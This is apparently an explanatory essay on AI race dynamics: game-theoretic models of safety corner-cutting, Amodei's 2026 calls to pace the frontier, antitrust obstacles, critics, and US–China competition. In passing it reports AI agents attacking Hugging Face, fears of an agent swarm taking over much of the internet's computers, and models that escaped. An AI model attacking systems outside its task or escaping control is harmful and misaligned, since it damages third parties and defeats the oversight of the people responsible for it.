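Halving the enmity between two teams that know nothing about capability eliminates the danger. A higher μ also makes the race safer, because skill then matters more relative to cutting corners. Extra teams usually add to the danger, which is an argument for merging projects, though a merger also concentrates power. But when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high, extra teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take big risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

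The most surprising result is that a leader cuts its safety precautions to stay ahead when it learns that a rival is close behind. This is a problem for anyone who wants developers to be more open, but an evaluator could confirm that a company kept its safety promises without revealing how good its next model is.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the model assumes a disaster affects all firms equally. Firms in the model also choose only once, so none can retaliate. *To regulate or not* (2019) spreads the race over many rounds and treats short and long races separately. Its unsafe developers move faster and avoid the cost of precautions, but they alone bear the risk. That assumption doesn't fit a catastrophe that harms everyone, though it may fit a product failure that ruins the developer.

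*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion, that players may race no matter how large the shared catastrophe is. The reason is easiest to see when a developer believes that slowing down won't make the winner's AI any safer. It then expects the same harm whether it races or not, so only the prize affects its decision. In the earlier example, a large enough loss could change the developer's mind because slowing down raised the chance of safety from 80% to 90%.

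Patience makes waiting more attractive in some models. In a version of the model in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), waiting lowers the yearly risk of ruin, and its benefit, as a share of future profits, is roughly that reduction divided by the sum of the yearly risk and the discount rate. If the risk is 4% a year and another year's work would lower it by one percentage point, waiting is worth about 1/14, or 7%, of future profits to a developer that discounts at 10%, and 1/4, or 25%, to one that doesn't discount at all. If arriving a year late would cost 30% of future profits, neither developer waits.

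### Calls to slow down together

A developer that won't slow down alone may do so if its rivals slow down too. Suppose a joint slowdown in the one-time race keeps the odds of winning even and raises the chance of safety to 95%. With a rival's win worth 20, each developer expects 0.95 × 60 = 57, which is more than the 50 it gets if both race. But a developer that secretly races while the other slows down has an 80% chance of winning, and expects 2 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20) = 77.6. An agreement to slow down therefore needs either a penalty of more than 20.6 for cheating or a way to catch a cheat before the race is over.

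On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the American government to help with this problem by backing international work on the technology and institutions that countries would need to control the speed of automated AI research. Their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", had 1,134 signatures at its launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Willison later counted 1,324, including those of Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

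Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that the signatories ask for the means to slow down later and don't call for a slowdown now. That probably made the letter easier to sign, since people who disagree about when to slow down can still agree that the ability to do so would be useful. The signatories complained of "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also described developers as unable to risk slowing down alone.

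On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for an immediate slowdown, for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. Second, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

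Amodei proposed three steps. Each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators. Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law required it. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weaker models of the time. He argued that an extra year or two of alignment work with current models could greatly reduce the risk.

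Sam Altman quickly agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, also expressed support. But Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities from the public would do little to prevent an AI from helping to build its successor inside the company.

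Anthropic and its competitors kept announcing more powerful models after the essay, as Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* notes. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

### Fourteen days

Amodei set out specific delays on 30 November, when Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making later models more capable. The company also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

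Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days wholly inadequate. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that AI would need six more generations to become dangerously capable once it was improving itself. If each wait simply added to the total, the time gained would be:

| Wait per model | Total over six generations |
| --- | --- |
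| 14 days (Anthropic's own rule) | 84 days |
| 60 days (lower end of the proposed law) | 360 days |
| 90 days (upper end of the proposed law) | 540 days |

Only the proposed law comes close to the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. Even these totals may be too high, because a company could use its previous model to continue capabilities research during each wait. Anthropic describes its own rule as an experiment and a first small step, and it might well lose ground if it waited 90 days while OpenAI and Google didn't wait at all. The gap between 14 days and 90 roughly indicates how much it thinks it can do alone without falling behind.

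Any speed limit also requires a way to measure speed. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers pacing to a pause. A waiting period avoids part of this problem because an evaluator inside the company can check dates and see which model did the work. But somebody still has to decide which models advance the frontier, and a developer might release several small improvements to avoid triggering the rule.

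### What rivals may legally agree

American law makes it risky for competitors to agree to slow development. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise to develop products more slowly looks much like a promise to produce less. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* says that legal protection for joint research covers slowdown agreements only partly. In December 2024 the government also withdrew its guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and it had not replaced them by July 2026, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

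Four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI subsidiary and Google in September 2026, on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They say the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which made the subscriptions less valuable. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* reports that the plaintiffs rely largely on the executives' public replies to Amodei on 12 September. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress for rules.

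The lawsuit shows how antitrust law can interfere with cooperation in the repeated game, where developers have to know that their rivals will slow down if they do. Lawfare quotes a leading developer as expecting to slow or pause if others near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". If courts treat such statements as part of an illegal agreement, lawyers will advise executives not to make them.

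Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" to let companies discuss some safety matters. Altman replied that they didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin. Most of the antitrust officials who have commented seem closer to Altman's view. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks existing law leaves room for safety work and has offered to meet any developer with a concern. He pointed to a 2014 policy statement that let companies share technical information about cyberattacks. But that statement doesn't settle whether companies may agree on when to train their next models, which is quite different from sharing details of an attack.

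Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they cooperated on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. AI companies could likewise use joint safety talks to agree on a low standard.

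Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust action may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, wrote on LinkedIn that agreements to prevent a catastrophe are legal because they increase output and competition. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies would have been safer if they had discussed shared safety protocols and let any delay result from those.

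A law that required every frontier developer to wait 90 days would avoid most of these problems. The companies wouldn't have to agree on anything, and any that cheated would face a penalty. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but Trump can veto its bills.

### Those who reject a slowdown

Trump refused to support Amodei's plan, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins", and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that nothing else would matter if China took the lead. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* observes that such statements put the winner's advantage at its maximum. In the one-time race, this means a rival's win is worth about 0. Racing then has a long-run value of 40, compared with 18 for slowing down, so an official who believed this would race no matter how far ahead he looked.

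David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, objects on more practical grounds. He said on X that a regulator would make AI models queue for approval and handicap the United States against China, which would not accept the same limits (Fortune, 2026). He also accused Anthropic and OpenAI of using safety as a pretext for a cartel. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* adds that expensive rules would burden new companies most. A waiting period only for frontier models would largely avoid that burden on new companies, though it would also protect whoever was ahead when it began.

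Mark Zuckerberg doubts that companies need a joint slowdown. He argues that customers never buy dangerous products, so a developer that doesn't correct its models' behaviour will fall behind. This is reasonable for a chatbot that gives its users bad advice. But the argument doesn't apply when models harm someone who isn't a customer, as in the attack on Hugging Face, or when a company uses a model only internally and so has no customers for it.

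Slowing down also means more deaths if AI speeds up medicine. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, takes this seriously. Someone who thinks the risk of catastrophe is very small could reasonably reject even a six-week delay for this reason, without being short-sighted.

Other critics want to stop rather than slow down. Häggström compares Amodei's plan to driving a little more slowly in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Amodei calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Zvi replies that this is an argument against stopping unilaterally, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone.

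In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that a race for market share is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially when Amodei's company is winning. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam distrusts the government instead and complains that Amodei says nothing about how to control the officials who could shut an AI down.

### China and the limits of an American slowdown

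Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Over six generations of models, Anthropic's own rule of waiting 14 days per model would use up less than three months of that lead, while the 60 days per model in the law Amodei proposes would use up almost a year. Sacks's objection is therefore weak against the rule and much stronger against the law, unless China slows down too or something else holds it back.

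Amodei proposes restricting China's access to advanced chips, protecting American models from theft, and stopping Chinese companies from training their models on the output of American ones. America's lead may also be more durable than it looks, because a Chinese developer that depends on copying American models will progress more slowly if those models improve more slowly. Zvi also doubts that China would push the frontier much further after catching up. But the restrictions make cooperation harder to negotiate. China's state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay an attempt to hold back the country's AI development.

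*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models this conflict as a race between two countries. The New Indian Express describes four possible outcomes. Both countries may prefer to pause, both may race, or both may want to pause but fear that the other will cheat. In the fourth, which the newspaper thinks Amodei's essay assumes, the leader pauses and the country behind sprints to catch up. Greater fear of a catastrophe makes the country behind stop sprinting, but cutting its supply of chips does not. On this account, evidence about accidents could do more to slow China than export controls. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that the case for racing has severe problems even for a government that cares only about its own country.

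The United States and China have taken a small step towards sharing such evidence. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on AI, which Reuters also reported. Amodei welcomed it. A government that learned how the other side's models had escaped might take the danger more seriously, but the channel doesn't limit what either country may build.

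An agreement on limits would have to deal with cheating. The New Indian Express compares such an agreement with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space but allowed them underground, where other countries couldn't reliably detect them. Amodei suggests the later American–Soviet talks on limiting missiles as a model for slowing self-improvement. Satellites could count missile launchers, but a data centre training a new model looks from the outside much like one running an existing model. Inspectors would probably have to work inside Chinese and American data centres, and neither government has agreed to admit them.
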